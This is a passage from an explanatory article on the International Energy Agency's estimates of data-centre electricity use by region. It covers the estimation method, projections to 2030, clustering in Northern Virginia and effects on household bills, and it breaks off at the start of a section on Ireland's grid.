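# Where data centres use electricity: the International Energy Agency's regional findings and the strain on local grids

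## How the IEA estimates data-centre electricity use by region

A data centre is a building full of servers, the computers that store and process data for websites, cloud services and artificial intelligence (AI). It also houses drives, network switches, cooling equipment and backup power. Companies and institutions ran about 85% of the world's data-centre capacity for their own use in 2005, but about 28% in 2024. The rest is in colocation and service-provider sites, which rent space or machines to many customers, and in the very large "hyperscale" facilities of firms such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

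The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Paris with 32 member countries, published *Energy and AI* in April 2025. IEA director Fatih Birol wrote in the foreword that governments and markets had often lacked the tools to understand what AI would mean for energy, and the report was meant to supply them. It estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's consumption. No one meters this total; the IEA calculates it from sales of computer equipment and then divides it among the world's regions. The reliability of each regional figure therefore depends on this method.

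### Units and kinds of capacity

A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours, a convenient unit for a country's yearly electricity use. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts and measures power, the rate at which a site draws electricity. A site that draws one gigawatt continuously for a year (8,760 hours) uses 8.76 TWh.

Data-centre capacity is measured in gigawatts, but the term "capacity" has several meanings. Installed IT capacity is the power of the servers, storage and network equipment. Total installed capacity adds cooling and other support equipment. Maximum designed capacity is what the site could need if its owner filled it completely, and it tends to be the largest of the three because operators usually fill a new building gradually. One sentence in the 2025 report mistakenly describes maximum designed capacity as often smaller than total installed capacity, but the rest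 of the report uses the sense given here. Property firms, consultants and operators do not all report the same kind of capacity, which is one reason published figures differ.

### From server shipments to terawatt-hours

The IEA uses a bottom-up method from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in the US, which has developed it over two decades. The IEA counts the machines, works out how much electricity each one draws, then adds the electricity used to run the building.

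The IEA starts with annual server shipments, which it takes from the market-research firm International Data Corporation (IDC) and compares with other trade sources such as Omdia and SemiAnalysis. IDC's series runs from 2019 to 2028, so it is partly a forecast. The IEA counts each server as part of the stock until the end of its assumed lifetime. In its central projection, the stock of servers grows by more than 60% by 2030, and about a third of that growth comes from owners keeping their machines longer. The IEA estimates the stock of storage from hard-drive shipments and the stock of network equipment from the number of network ports per server.

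Next comes the electricity each server uses. A server draws power even when it has nothing to do, so the model treats idle power separately:

average power = idle power + (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation

A server's maximum power is the most it draws in operation, which differs from its rated power, especially for servers with AI chips. Utilisation is the share of its computing capacity in use. The IEA estimates that modern servers draw around 35% of their rated power when idle, and that average utilisation is below 20% in small company-run sites and up to 50% in hyperscale ones. A server that draws 350 watts when idle and a maximum of 1,000 watts would average 480 watts at 20% utilisation and 675 watts at 50%. At the higher utilisation, it does two and a half times the work for about 40% more electricity, which helps explain why the move to large sites held down consumption in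 the early 2010s.

Wattage has since become the harder part to estimate. A server with two accelerators (the specialised chips that train and run AI models) has a rated power below 2 kilowatts, while one with eight can exceed 10 kilowatts. In the central projection, accelerated servers remain under a tenth of installed servers to 2030 but account for almost half of the growth in data-centre electricity use.

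The last step is to multiply the electricity used by all computing equipment by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data centre's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment alone. The world average PUE for 2024 was 1.41, so each kilowatt-hour used for computing required another 0.41 kWh for cooling, power supply and lighting. Computing equipment used 295 TWh that year, which gives a total of 416 TWh, rounded to 415 in the main text. PUE ranged from 1.14 in hyperscale sites to 1.92 in company-run ones.

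### How the world total becomes regional figures

The IEA's model starts from a world stock of equipment and divides it among regions, rather than counting machines in each country. According to the report's methodological annex, the IEA relies mainly on IDC's regional breakdown of the market. For finer detail, it also considers a 2016 World Bank index of digital adoption and published data on data-centre market revenues. Figures for smaller regions therefore depend more on these indirect measures. The annex gives no weights for these factors, so an outsider cannot reproduce the split from it.

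After the IEA assigns a region its share of the equipment, the rest of the estimate depends mostly on the region's mix of data-centre types and its PUE. PUE varies with climate, because hot places need more cooling, and with the mix of types. For 2024 the IEA uses 1.32 for the United States, 1.45 for Europe, 1.50 for China and 1.92 for the Middle East. At those values, 100 TWh of computing would count as 132 TWh in the United States and 192 TWh in the Middle East.

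The IEA uses the same assumptions about server lifetimes, power consumption, idle power and utilisation in every region, based on estimates for the United States. As a result, the load factor, meaning the average draw as a share of installed capacity, falls between 46% and 50% in every region. This narrow range is not evidence that servers are used equally heavily across regions.

### Why capacity is a poor guide to consumption

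The world's data centres used 415 TWh in 2024, an average draw of about 47 GW over the year's 8,760 hours. That is about 49% of their total installed capacity of 97 GW, mostly because servers sit idle or work below their maximum, with their cooling turned down to match.

Multiplying an announced gigawatt by the hours in a year overstates electricity use because it assumes that the campus is full and always running at capacity, and these errors compound. Suppose a developer announces a 1 GW campus and has filled 60% of it after three years. Simple multiplication gives 8.76 TWh a year, but at the world's average load factor, the installed equipment would use about 2.6 TWh. AI servers tend to be busier than conventional ones, so a real AI campus might use more than that, though still far less than 8.76 TWh. Some announced campuses never open.

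Texas is an extreme case. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the April 2026 update to the original report, describes the queue of large electricity users waiting to connect to the grid run by ERCOT, the state's grid operator. The queue grew from around 63 GW in December 2024, about three-quarters of it data centres, to more than 230 GW by January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW. If every project in the queue ran at full power all year, they would use about 2,000 TWh, four times as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025. Developers can apply long before they have a building, and only a limited share of these projects may ever exist. A shipment-based model avoids most of this problem because it counts machines that factories make and sell.

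### The projections and the 2026 update

The IEA's central projection, the Base Case, assumes current regulation. It follows industry forecasts of server shipments to 2028 and extends the trend after that. It projects that data centres will use about 945 TWh in 2030, just under 3% of world electricity consumption. Three sensitivity cases vary the uptake of AI, the pace of efficiency gains and the severity of bottlenecks.

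| Case | Main assumption | Total installed capacity, 2030 (GW) | Electricity use, 2030 (TWh) | Electricity use, 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Industry shipment forecasts, current regulation | 226 | 946 | 1,193 |
| Lift-Off | Faster AI uptake, fewer local constraints | 305 | 1,264 | 1,719 |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for digital services, less electricity per task | 185 | 792 | 972 |
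| Headwinds | Slower AI uptake, tighter bottlenecks | 158 | 669 | 707 |

The load factor in 2030 is between 47% and 49% in all four cases, so the range of about 670 to 1,260 TWh comes almost entirely from differences in how much equipment the world will install, rather than how heavily it is used. The IEA treats its 2035 figures as exploratory because industry forecasts reach only three to five years ahead.

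A year later, the IEA's central projection had barely changed. The agency estimates that consumption grew by 17% in 2025 to 485 TWh, and projects that it will reach 950 TWh in 2030, which implies growth of about 14% a year. It notes that the 2025 growth was in line with its projections. But the 2025 figure is itself an estimate based on shipments, so the match supports the shipment forecast without testing the assumptions about wattage, utilisation and cooling.

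The IEA made only a small revision to its Base Case, citing physical and financial limits on growth. It accepts that recent trends seem to call for a higher Base Case, since the largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were expected to spend 75% more in 2026, and project pipelines were growing fast. But analysts think the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027, roughly the rate the Base Case already assumes. Transformers take two to three years to arrive, and a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. Investors have also become more cautious about spending that exceeds the companies' own cash.

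This answer is convincing for the next year or two, while a memory shortage limits how many servers anyone can buy, but less convincing for 2029 and 2030. A new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation, so the shortage could ease well before the end of the decade. The IEA also expects the constraints it identifies to loosen with time. It now considers the Lift-Off Case less likely in the near term but sees room for higher growth after 2030.

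The agency's latest figure is slightly higher again. In the *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, it projects that data centres will use about 1,000 TWh by the end of the decade, as reported in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026). Because the number is so round, it is hard to tell whether it is a small upward revision or 950 TWh rounded up.

### Why even the past is an estimate

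The IEA's figures are uncertain for past years as well as for 2030, and it calls all of its historical data "estimates, not measurements". Very few governments require data centres to report their electricity use, and most data-centre companies do not publish it separately. Detailed data on installed capacity are available only through expensive subscriptions. Figures on shipments of AI servers are scarce, which matters because each server uses so much power.

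Company reports are of limited help. The IEA puts the combined electricity use of Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta at 110 TWh in 2024, up 20% in a year. This total is partly inferred, because the agency had to work out Amazon's electricity use from the company's water figures.

Studies also differ in what they count as data-centre electricity use. The IEA excludes the telecommunication networks that connect data centres to their users, which consumed around 280 TWh in 2023, and counts cryptocurrency mining separately, at around 125 TWh. An estimate that included mining would be about a third higher, even with the same assumptions about servers.

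The IEA tested how much the choice of method matters by comparing its own figure for 2023, about 360 TWh, with three groups of estimates: all the published ones, the high-quality global studies, and totals added up from company-level data. The full set varies widely, but the IEA reports that careful studies using several data sources reach broadly similar results, which agree with its own. The comparison draws on research by George Kamiya and Vlad Coroamă. Kamiya also contributed to the analysis and drafting of the IEA report, and Coroamă was one of its peer reviewers, so the comparison is not a fully independent check, though that does not make it wrong.

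China is the largest source of uncertainty in the regional estimates. The IEA attributes about a quarter of the world's data-centre electricity use to China but warns that substantial gaps in the data make an accurate estimate difficult. If the shipment data miss servers that Chinese buyers installed, both China's figure and the world total are too low. If the data count the servers but assign too few of them to China, the world total may be about right, but another region's figure is too high.

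## What the IEA finds for each country and region

Data-centre electricity use varies greatly between regions, even allowing for the doubt about China. The United States, China and Europe accounted for about 85% of it in 2024. The table gives the IEA's estimates for that year and its projected Base Case growth to 2030, both from *Energy and AI*.

| Region | Use in 2024 (TWh) | Share of the region's electricity, 2024 | Growth, 2024–2030 (TWh) | Use per person, 2024 (kWh) | Use per person, 2030 (kWh) |
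|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 180 | over 4% | about 240 (+130%) | about 540 | over 1,200 |
| China | about 100 | 1.1% | about 175 (+170%) | about 70 | about 200 |
| Europe | about 70 | just under 2% | over 45 (+70%) | just under 100 | 165 |
| Japan | under 20 | about 2% | about 15 (+80%) | not given | 270 |

Data centres' electricity use worldwide rises by about 530 TWh over the six years. The United States and China together account for about 415 TWh of that increase, or nearly 80%.

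By 2030, data centre electricity use per person in the US will be roughly a tenth of an American household's annual consumption. By the IEA's own figures, the US level per person was between five and six times Europe's in 2024 and will be between four and five times Japan's in 2030. The agency therefore overstates the gap when it describes the US level as an order of magnitude above any other region's.

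These per-person figures depend on where the servers are, and people often use servers in another country. Over 40% of people online in Brazil, India, Indonesia and the United States say they regularly use generative AI, according to the IEA. If someone in Jakarta uses a chatbot that runs in Singapore, the electricity counts towards Singapore's figure.

### Why 15 TWh can be more than half of a country's growth

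Data centres account for almost half of the growth in US electricity demand to 2030, more than half in Japan and as much as a fifth in Malaysia, according to the IEA. Each share is the rise in data-centre electricity use divided by the rise in all electricity use over the same period. It can be high because data-centre use is growing a lot or because other demand is growing very little.

Data centres account for a large share of Japan's growth in electricity demand because total demand is rising slowly. If the 15 TWh they add is more than half of the country's growth, total demand must rise by less than 30 TWh in six years. Japan uses a little over 900 TWh a year, so that is an increase of about 3%. In the United States, data centres add 240 TWh, nearly half of a total rise of about 500 TWh.

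Japan's share is sensitive to changes in other electricity uses because the growth in total demand is so small. If those other uses grew by 30 TWh, data centres would account for a third of the growth, even though they used as much as before. If other uses shrank, the share would exceed 100%. In *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, the IEA expects Japan's total demand to grow faster than it has recently, so this share could fall without any change in the country's data centres.

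More recent figures allow us to calculate the shares for 2025 to 2030. The data-centre growth below comes from the regional data in the IEA's 2026 update, and the growth in all electricity use comes from the agency's five-year forecast, *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*.

| Region | Data-centre growth, 2025–2030 (TWh) | Growth in all electricity use, 2025–2030 (TWh) | Data centres' share of growth |
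|---|---|---|---|
| World | 460 | 5,400 | 9% |
| United States | 202 | over 420 | just under half |
| China | 160 | about 2,600 | 6% |
| Europe | 42 | about 300 (EU only) | at most 14% |

The European share is a ceiling for the EU, because the data-centre figure also covers countries such as the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland.

The IEA projects that data centres will account for more than 20% of the growth in electricity demand in advanced economies to 2030. In emerging and developing economies, the share is about 5%, because factories, air conditioners and electric vehicles are pushing up demand there much faster. The world figure is just under a tenth.

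### The United States

Electricity use in advanced economies was roughly flat for 15 years, as efficiency gains and industrial restructuring offset new uses. US demand is growing again. It rose by 2.8% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise by close to 2% a year to 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade. Data centres account for about half of the growth, and air conditioning, heat pumps and new semiconductor and battery factories also contribute.

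Electricity use by US data centres had been rising by about 12% a year since 2015, well before the current AI boom. The IEA expects data centres to use more electricity by 2030 than the country's production of aluminium, steel, cement, chemicals and all other energy-intensive goods combined. The US used 4,536 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to Switchgear Magazine. Data centres therefore used about 5% of the total, and on the IEA's projections they will use between 8% and 9% in 2030.

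Public policy mostly encourages this growth. The IEA counts at least 37 states that had tax incentives for data centres in late 2025. Natural gas supplies over 40% of the sector's power, more than any other source, and the IEA expects it to provide the most additional supply to 2030.

### China

Electricity use by China's data centres grew by 15% a year between 2015 and 2024, about twice as fast as the country's total electricity use. China's share of the world's data-centre electricity use rose from under 20% to about 25% in a decade. In 2024 its data centres used roughly as much electricity as its electric vehicles, according to the IEA.

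Data-centre growth in China is small compared with the growth in the country's total electricity demand. The IEA expects total demand to rise by an average of 520 TWh a year to 2030, which is more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. Industry accounted for half of the increase over the past five years. An error of 50 TWh in forecasting data-centre growth would equal about 2% of China's expected five-year increase in total demand, compared with about 12% in the United States.

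Most of China's data centres are in the east, where power plants burn a lot of coal. Coal supplies about 70% of the sector's electricity. The government's "East Data, West Compute" programme aims to put more computing in western provinces, which have abundant wind and solar power, and to send the data east over fibre-optic cables. A large upgrade to that network entered service in 2025, according to the IEA. Some provinces also require data centres to be built alongside renewable generation. Even so, the IEA expects coal and renewables each to supply around 90 TWh more electricity to data centres by 2030, with coal use for data centres falling only after that.

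China's government supports the industry, but senior officials, including the president, have warned against overinvestment. By early 2026, the country had registered 42 clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips each. The IEA also reports a large number of cancelled projects.

### Europe and Japan

Europe's data centres use more electricity each year, but their share of the world total is falling. The IEA's regional data give a share of 18% in 2023, 15% in 2025 and 12% in 2030. China overtakes Europe in data-centre electricity use per person before the end of the decade.

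The European Commission wants to reverse this trend by tripling the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The projects now planned in the EU add up to 2.3 times its installed capacity, according to the IEA. The agency's Base Case projects much slower growth, with installed capacity in the whole of Europe rising from 17 GW in 2025 to 27 GW in 2030, a factor of about 1.6. If the EU came close to its target, Europe's data centres would use well above the projected 114 TWh in 2030. Renewables and nuclear power together are due to supply 85% of their electricity by then.

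Japan and South Korea together use about 5% of the world's data-centre electricity, and the IEA expects them to keep that share. Fossil fuels supply most of that electricity today, but renewables and nuclear power are due to supply nearly 60% by 2030, up from 35%.

### India and Southeast Asia

India has about 950 million internet users and a large software industry, but its data centres used only about 9 TWh in 2024, or 0.5% of the country's electricity. Installed capacity doubled in the four years to June 2024, reaching 2 GW, and the IEA expects nearly 5 GW by 2030. One reason for the growth is that India requires companies in some sectors to store data inside the country. The government also offers money through the IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of $1.2 billion, and the state of Uttar Pradesh exempts new data centres from electricity duty and transmission charges for ten years.

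At a typical load factor, 5 GW would use a little over 20 TWh a year. The increase since 2024 would be about 2% of the 570 TWh that the IEA expects India to add to its total demand between 2025 and 2030. Weather affects demand far more. An early monsoon in 2025 reduced the need for air conditioning and irrigation pumps, and demand grew by only 1.4% that year. In *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026), the IEA forecasts 7% growth for 2026. The difference between those two growth rates amounts to over 100 TWh, more than ten times what India's data centres used in 2024.

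The IEA expects data-centre electricity use in Southeast Asia to more than double by 2030, led partly by Singapore and the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor. Data centres could account for a fifth of the growth in Malaysia's electricity demand, making it the clearest exception to the 5% average for emerging economies. The IEA names Malaysia as a main location for the more than 6 GW of projects that developers have proposed across the region. Indonesia also has many projects, though most are at an early stage. Coal is still a main source of power for data centres in both India and Southeast Asia, but the IEA expects renewables to overtake it by 2035.

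### Africa and the shortage of capacity in emerging economies

Africa's data centres used 1.4 TWh in 2024, about as much as US data centres used in three days. That is less than 1 kWh per person, and the IEA expects it to reach just under 2 kWh by 2030. It expects South Africa to be far ahead of the rest of the continent by then, at over 25 kWh per person. With around 65 million people, South Africa would account for more than half of the 2.9 TWh projected for Africa in 2030.

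Emerging and developing economies other than China have half of the world's internet users but less than 10% of its data-centre capacity. The IEA names unreliable electricity as a main barrier. As evidence, it gives the average hours a year that customers went without power between 2016 and 2020, based mostly on World Bank surveys. In the group with the most outages, every country averaged more than 100 hours a year, and some regions exceeded 700. The averages for the United States, China, Japan and the European Union were all below 20 hours.

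A data centre has to keep running through those hours. Batteries take over instantly but last only a few minutes to an hour, long enough for generators to start. In most countries the generators rarely run, but at 700 hours a year they would run 8% of the time, and the owner would pay for the fuel and maintenance. A business can avoid this by renting servers abroad.

This explanation is plausible for the countries with the worst outages, but it cannot account for the whole gap. Emerging economies outside the high-outage group also averaged less than 20 hours of outages, and the IEA does not show how much capacity each group has. Income and internet access matter too. Only about 60% of people in emerging and developing economies have reliable internet access, and fixed broadband takes up ten times as large a share of household income there as in advanced economies. India has doubled its capacity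 despite long-standing problems with grid reliability, which suggests that a large market can make backup power worth paying for.

### How the projections compare with 2025 and with a rival forecast

The 2026 update left the regional projections for 2030 almost unchanged but added an estimate for 2025. The last column below shows how fast each region's data centre electricity use would have to grow from its 2025 level to reach the IEA's figure for 2030.

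| Region | 2024 (TWh) | 2025 (TWh) | Growth in 2025 | 2030 (TWh) | Yearly growth needed, 2025–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 416 | 485 | 17% | 945 | 14% |
| United States | 183 | 224 | 22% | 426 | 14% |
| China | 102 | 117 | 15% | 277 | 19% |
| Europe | 68 | 72 | 6% | 114 | 10% |
| Rest of Asia Pacific | 48 | 56 | 17% | 101 | 13% |

Worldwide electricity use by data centres was on track with the IEA's projection in 2025, but growth was split differently among regions than the IEA projects. The United States added 41 TWh, or about 60% of world growth, and could reach its 2030 figure even if its growth slowed considerably. China and Europe both need to grow faster to reach theirs. Faster growth in China is hard to reconcile with the official warnings and cancelled projects. If the world total proves right, the United States may well account for more of it than the IEA projects.

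Data centres made up half of the growth in US electricity use in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). The regional data give a similar share of 44%, with data centres adding 41 TWh of the total increase of about 93 TWh. This supports the projected share of nearly half, although the data-centre figure is a modelled estimate and a cold winter raised demand for heating. In a milder year, the same growth in data centres would have been a larger share of the total.

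Even the global increase in data centres' electricity use for 2025 is uncertain. The 2026 update puts it at around 70 TWh, while Switchgear Magazine cites another IEA estimate of about 60 TWh. The difference is about as much electricity as all of India's data centres use.

The IEA expects installed data centre capacity in the Middle East to grow from 0.4 GW in 2025 to 0.7 GW in 2030, when the region's data centres would use 3 TWh. But developers have announced almost 10 GW of projects there. A single fully equipped 1 GW campus, running at the region's usual load factor, would use almost 4 TWh a year, more than the IEA projects for the whole region. The agency notes that most projects of this size are at a very early stage, and the conflict in the Middle East has made their future harder to predict.

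Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which developed the IEA's method, published its own US forecast in December 2024. It estimated that US data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, and projected that they would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7% to 12%. If consumption grew steadily between the IEA's figures for 2025 and 2030, it would reach about 330 TWh in 2028, just above the bottom of that range.

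Part of the difference is in the starting point, since the IEA's estimate for 2023 is only 154 TWh. The laboratory models the United States directly, not as a share of a world total. The rest comes from assumptions about the future. The laboratory's range allows for different numbers of AI servers, levels of use and cooling needs. The IEA's Base Case follows a single path for server shipments, which the shortage of memory chips now helps to limit. If US use kept growing at its 2025 rate, it would reach about 410 TWh in 2028, well inside the laboratory's range, so the IEA's US projection looks more likely to be too low than too high.

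China's current data centre electricity use is so uncertain that forecasts can differ widely even if they assume the same growth rate. Applying the IEA's growth rate to a 2025 figure of 175 TWh instead of 117 TWh gives about 415 TWh in 2030 instead of 277 TWh.

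## Why data centres cluster, and how Northern Virginia came to lead

Data centres tend to be built close together, so a national total shows little about the load on any one grid. Five clusters account for almost half of US capacity, according to the IEA. The largest, in Northern Virginia, is also the largest in the world, and readers can check its size and the reasons it grew there in Virginia's public records.

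### How the IEA measures concentration

The IEA uses a nearest-neighbour index. It compares the average distance between each site and its closest neighbour with the distance to expect if the same number of sites lay scattered at random, which is:

expected distance = 1 ÷ (2 × √density)

Suppose a square region 100 km on each side has 25 data centres, or 0.0025 per square kilometre. Random scattering would put the average site 10 km from its closest neighbour. If the real average is 2 km, the ratio is 0.2. The IEA inverts the ratio so that a higher score means tighter clustering, which gives a score of 5. A regular grid with 20 km between neighbours would score 0.5. (The IEA also converts the ratio to a linear scale, which would change these scores but not their order.)

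The agency compares data centres with factories, power plants, steel plants and mines on this index and on distance from cities. It concludes that data centres tend to be concentrated and close to cities. A cluster of data centres therefore shares its grid with a city's homes and businesses, whereas a mine, which can also draw a lot of power, has to be where the ore is, often far from any city.

The index counts small and huge sites equally, and it cannot distinguish scattered pairs of sites from one dense group. The IEA's cluster maps are more useful here because they group data centres within 100 km of each other and add up the power of their computing equipment. The ten largest clusters in 2024 were Northern Virginia, Beijing, Chicago, Singapore, Shanghai, the Pearl River Delta (Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong), Dallas, Dublin, Omaha and London.

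Sources agree that Northern Virginia ranks first, but they differ on the other markets. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the Virginia legislature's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), uses data from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield. It lists the area around Hillsboro, Oregon, as the second-largest US market, but that area is not among the IEA's ten.

### Shares of electricity in US states

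Data centres use more than 10% of the electricity supply in six US states, and 25% in Virginia, according to the IEA. These figures probably come from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research body that works with US power companies, because they match its estimates for 2023. The table lists the six states from EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* (2024), with Texas for comparison.

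| State | Data-centre use, 2023 (TWh) | Share of the state's electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 33.9 | 25.6% |
| North Dakota | 3.9 | 15.4% |
| Nebraska | 4.0 | 11.7% |
| Iowa | 6.2 | 11.4% |
| Oregon | 6.4 | 11.4% |
| Wyoming | 1.9 | 11.3% |
| Texas | 21.8 | 4.6% |

Data centres in Texas used almost twelve times as much electricity as those in Wyoming, but they accounted for under 5% of the state's electricity use because Texas uses so much for other purposes.

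EPRI's state estimates are rougher than they look. For North Dakota, Nebraska, Iowa and Wyoming, the figure is exactly a whole number of megawatts multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year, as if demand never varied. If those megawatts are the sites' capacity and not their average draw, the shares for these states are too high. EPRI's state figures add up to 152 TWh, close to the IEA's US estimate of 154 TWh for 2023, so any errors seem to cancel out nationally, though they may not within a small state.

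Commercial customers in Virginia bought nearly 30 TWh more electricity in 2025 than in 2019, according to CleanTechnica's *Commercial Electricity Sales Have Soared in Virginia, Driven by Data Centers* (2026), which reproduces text from the US Energy Information Administration. The agency attributes the rise largely to data centres, though electric vehicles and the electrification of buildings also contributed. The increase is nearly as large as EPRI's estimate of the total electricity used by Virginia's data centres in 2023. This separate evidence makes it plausible that data centres used about a quarter of the state's electricity that year, and their share is probably higher now.

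EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) gives the newest figure for data centres' share of Virginia's electricity demand, but only as "more than 25%". S&P Global reports a figure of 27% from Dominion Energy, the state's main utility, but that is a share of Dominion's own demand, and other utilities serve parts of Virginia.

### What draws data centres to the same places

The delay in sending data, called latency, grows with distance. It matters most for services such as financial transactions, so many data centres are near large cities and the main fibre-optic routes. Data centres also exchange data with each other, so it helps to build new ones near existing ones.

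Many other places lack suitable land or access to power. JLARC found that a modern campus needs a large, flat site close to a high-voltage transmission line, preferably 230 kilovolts. Many counties in Southwest Virginia would welcome the tax revenue but have no such site.

An established cluster also has the right workers. A typical data centre of 250,000 square feet employs about 50 people full time, but around 1,500 work on the site at the height of construction. In Northern Virginia, electricians and pipefitters can finish one project and move to the next without leaving the state. One electrical workers' union there expanded its apprenticeship courses from 300 trainees to 500 over several years to keep up with demand.

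The effect of tax policy is harder to judge. Virginia exempts qualifying data centres from sales tax on servers, cooling equipment and generators, which saved the companies and their tenants $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. On a building that costs $250 million to $325 million to build and equip, the initial saving is about $9 million to $15.5 million, and the owner saves again when it replaces the servers, usually every five years. Companies told JLARC that the exemption was a key factor in where they built, though they have an interest in keeping it.

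JLARC also points to California and New Jersey, which offer no exemption and have small markets for places so close to Silicon Valley and New York's banks. This suggests that exemptions matter, but expensive power and land in both states may also explain their small markets. By late 2024, all of Virginia's neighbours and most other states had a similar exemption. Virginia's exemption therefore no longer sets it apart from most competitors, although it could lose projects if it were the only state to end its exemption.

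### How Northern Virginia became the largest market

Data-processing companies settled in Northern Virginia in the mid-20th century to be near their customers in the federal government. In the 1990s, the region became the site of one of the four original Network Access Points of the commercial internet, where separate networks exchanged traffic. Telecommunications companies followed, and the region became a major junction of the country's fibre network.

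Despite this early start, Virginia lost a $1 billion data-centre project to North Carolina in 2009. Its tax exemption applied to very few localities at the time, and in 2010 it adopted a statewide one. Local governments also sped up their approvals, and utilities planned capacity in advance. Northern Virginia became the world's largest market only in 2016, according to the IEA, and its capacity then grew by 20% a year.

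The order of events is consistent with policy having turned an early advantage into dominance. But cloud computing was also growing quickly in those years, and a region with good fibre, cheap power and large government customers would have gained from that growth anyway. One region's history is not enough to separate the effect of policy from that of cloud growth.

The IEA puts installed capacity in Loudoun and Prince William counties at over 5 GW, with more than 3 GW under development. The cluster on the IEA's map, which uses a 100 km rule, covers a much wider area, including Fairfax County and the Maryland suburbs of Washington.

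JLARC puts data centres' peak demand at about 5 GW for the whole of Virginia, with about half in Loudoun County and 80% in Loudoun, Prince William and Fairfax together. The IEA's figure differs because it measures installed capacity, which data centres rarely use in full, while JLARC's comes from the utilities' forecasts of peak demand in 2024.

### Contracted demand and household bills

Dominion's contracts with data-centre developers total far more than the region's existing capacity. They rose from about 40 GW in December 2024 to 47 GW in autumn 2025 (S&P Global, 2025). *Dominion Energy Secures Over 5GW of New Contracted Data Center Capacity* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports another 11% rise in the first half of 2026, which would bring the total to about 54 GW. Blackwell (2026), the head of Dominion's data-centre practice, told the regional grid operator, PJM, that the data centres Dominion already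 serves drew 4 GW during the 2025 peak.

Much of the 54 GW may never materialise. Dominion counts a project as contracted once the developer has authorised the utility to begin engineering a substation, well before the two sign an agreement for electric service. Dominion has recently connected about 1 GW a year, and at that pace connecting all 54 GW would take more than fifty years. In Dominion Energy's *2025 20-Year Data Center Forecast* (2025), seven of the utility's 54 data-centre customers account for 72% of demand, so a change of plan at one company could leave the utility with equipment that other customers have to pay for.

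Virginia's electricity demand was essentially flat from 2006 to 2020. An independent forecast commissioned by JLARC shows it doubling within ten years, mainly because of data centres, if nothing limits construction. Even without the state's clean-energy law, meeting that demand would require a large new gas plant of 1,500 MW almost every year for 15 years, along with many other projects. JLARC considers this very difficult, so it also modelled a case in which Virginia meets only half of the demand.

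A typical Dominion household, using 1,000 kWh a month, paid about $90 a month for generation and transmission in 2023. JLARC estimates how much data-centre growth would add to that by 2040, in 2024 dollars:

| Case | Added monthly cost by 2040 |
|---|---|
| Half of the demand met | $14 |
| All of the demand met, without the clean-energy law | $33 |
| All of the demand met, with the clean-energy law | $37 |

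These amounts exclude local distribution and many of the transmission projects the region would need, so they are not forecasts of the total cost.

JLARC found that data centres were paying their full cost of service in 2024. Households would pay more in future because utilities spread the cost of new power plants and lines across their customers, and demand that outpaces supply raises the price of electricity for everyone. Regulators can address the first cause. In August 2026, Virginia's State Corporation Commission ordered Dominion to assign some transmission costs directly to data centres (DiGangi, 2026, *Dominion ordered to directly assign some transmission costs to data centers*). The commission may consider extending this to costs further upstream in a later case. JLARC also suggests minimum payments, and cites a proposal by the utility AEP Ohio to make data centres above 25 MW pay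 for at least 85% of their expected energy for 12 years, even if they use less.

Higher market prices are harder for Virginia to prevent on its own, because it buys power in a market that PJM runs across several states. If Virginia turned data centres away and they moved to Ohio, which is in the same market, Virginia households could still pay more.

### Whether clustering is easing

Training an AI model does not require quick responses to users, so a company can do it far from large cities. The IEA gives Las Vegas and El Paso as examples of newer locations. They have less than 500 MW of installed capacity between them, but cheap land, cheap renewable power and tax incentives have attracted very large projects. Even so, half of the US capacity under development is in markets that already have more than 1 GW installed.

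The IEA also reports that the world's ten largest markets have over 15% of all capacity under development, and takes this as a sign of their continued appeal. It could equally be a sign that construction is spreading out, if those markets together hold well over 15% of existing capacity. Northern Virginia alone has 13% of the world's operating capacity by Cushman & Wakefield's count, although that count probably misses many smaller sites and so overstates the region's share.

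Within Virginia, developers are moving south along the I-95 motorway as land in the established counties runs short and local rules tighten. By late 2024, seven localities without data centres had approved campuses or were considering applications. Amazon Web Services has agreed to invest $35 billion in new Virginia locations by 2040. Some of these places, such as the area around Fredericksburg, are within 100 km of Loudoun County, so data centres there would enlarge the existing cluster on the IEA's map.

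Data centre capacity is also growing in new states. *Powering Intelligence*, a brief by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues on EPRI's 2026 projections, names Ohio, Indiana, Pennsylvania and Louisiana, and suggests that developers now give more weight to power and land. In its medium scenario, data centres use more than 20% of the electricity in each of eight states by 2030, including Indiana, where EPRI had put the 2023 share at 0.2%.

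Virginia's share rises as well, to between 39% and 57% by 2030 in the brief, or 41% to 59% in EPRI's accompanying Q&A. EPRI builds its scenarios from announced projects and includes cryptocurrency mining, and it projects US use of 380 to 790 TWh in 2030. The IEA's figure of 426 TWh is near the bottom of that range, so if it is right, Virginia's share is more likely to be at the lower end too. Even at 39%, data centres would use a far larger share of the state's electricity than they do today.

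## What concentration does to a local grid: Ireland and other strained places

Ireland shows most clearly how a cluster of data centres affects a grid, because its figures come from electricity meters, while the IEA's regional figures come from a model. Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) published the latest series in July 2026.

| Year | Data centres (GWh) | All other customers (GWh) | Data centres' share |
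|---|---|---|---|
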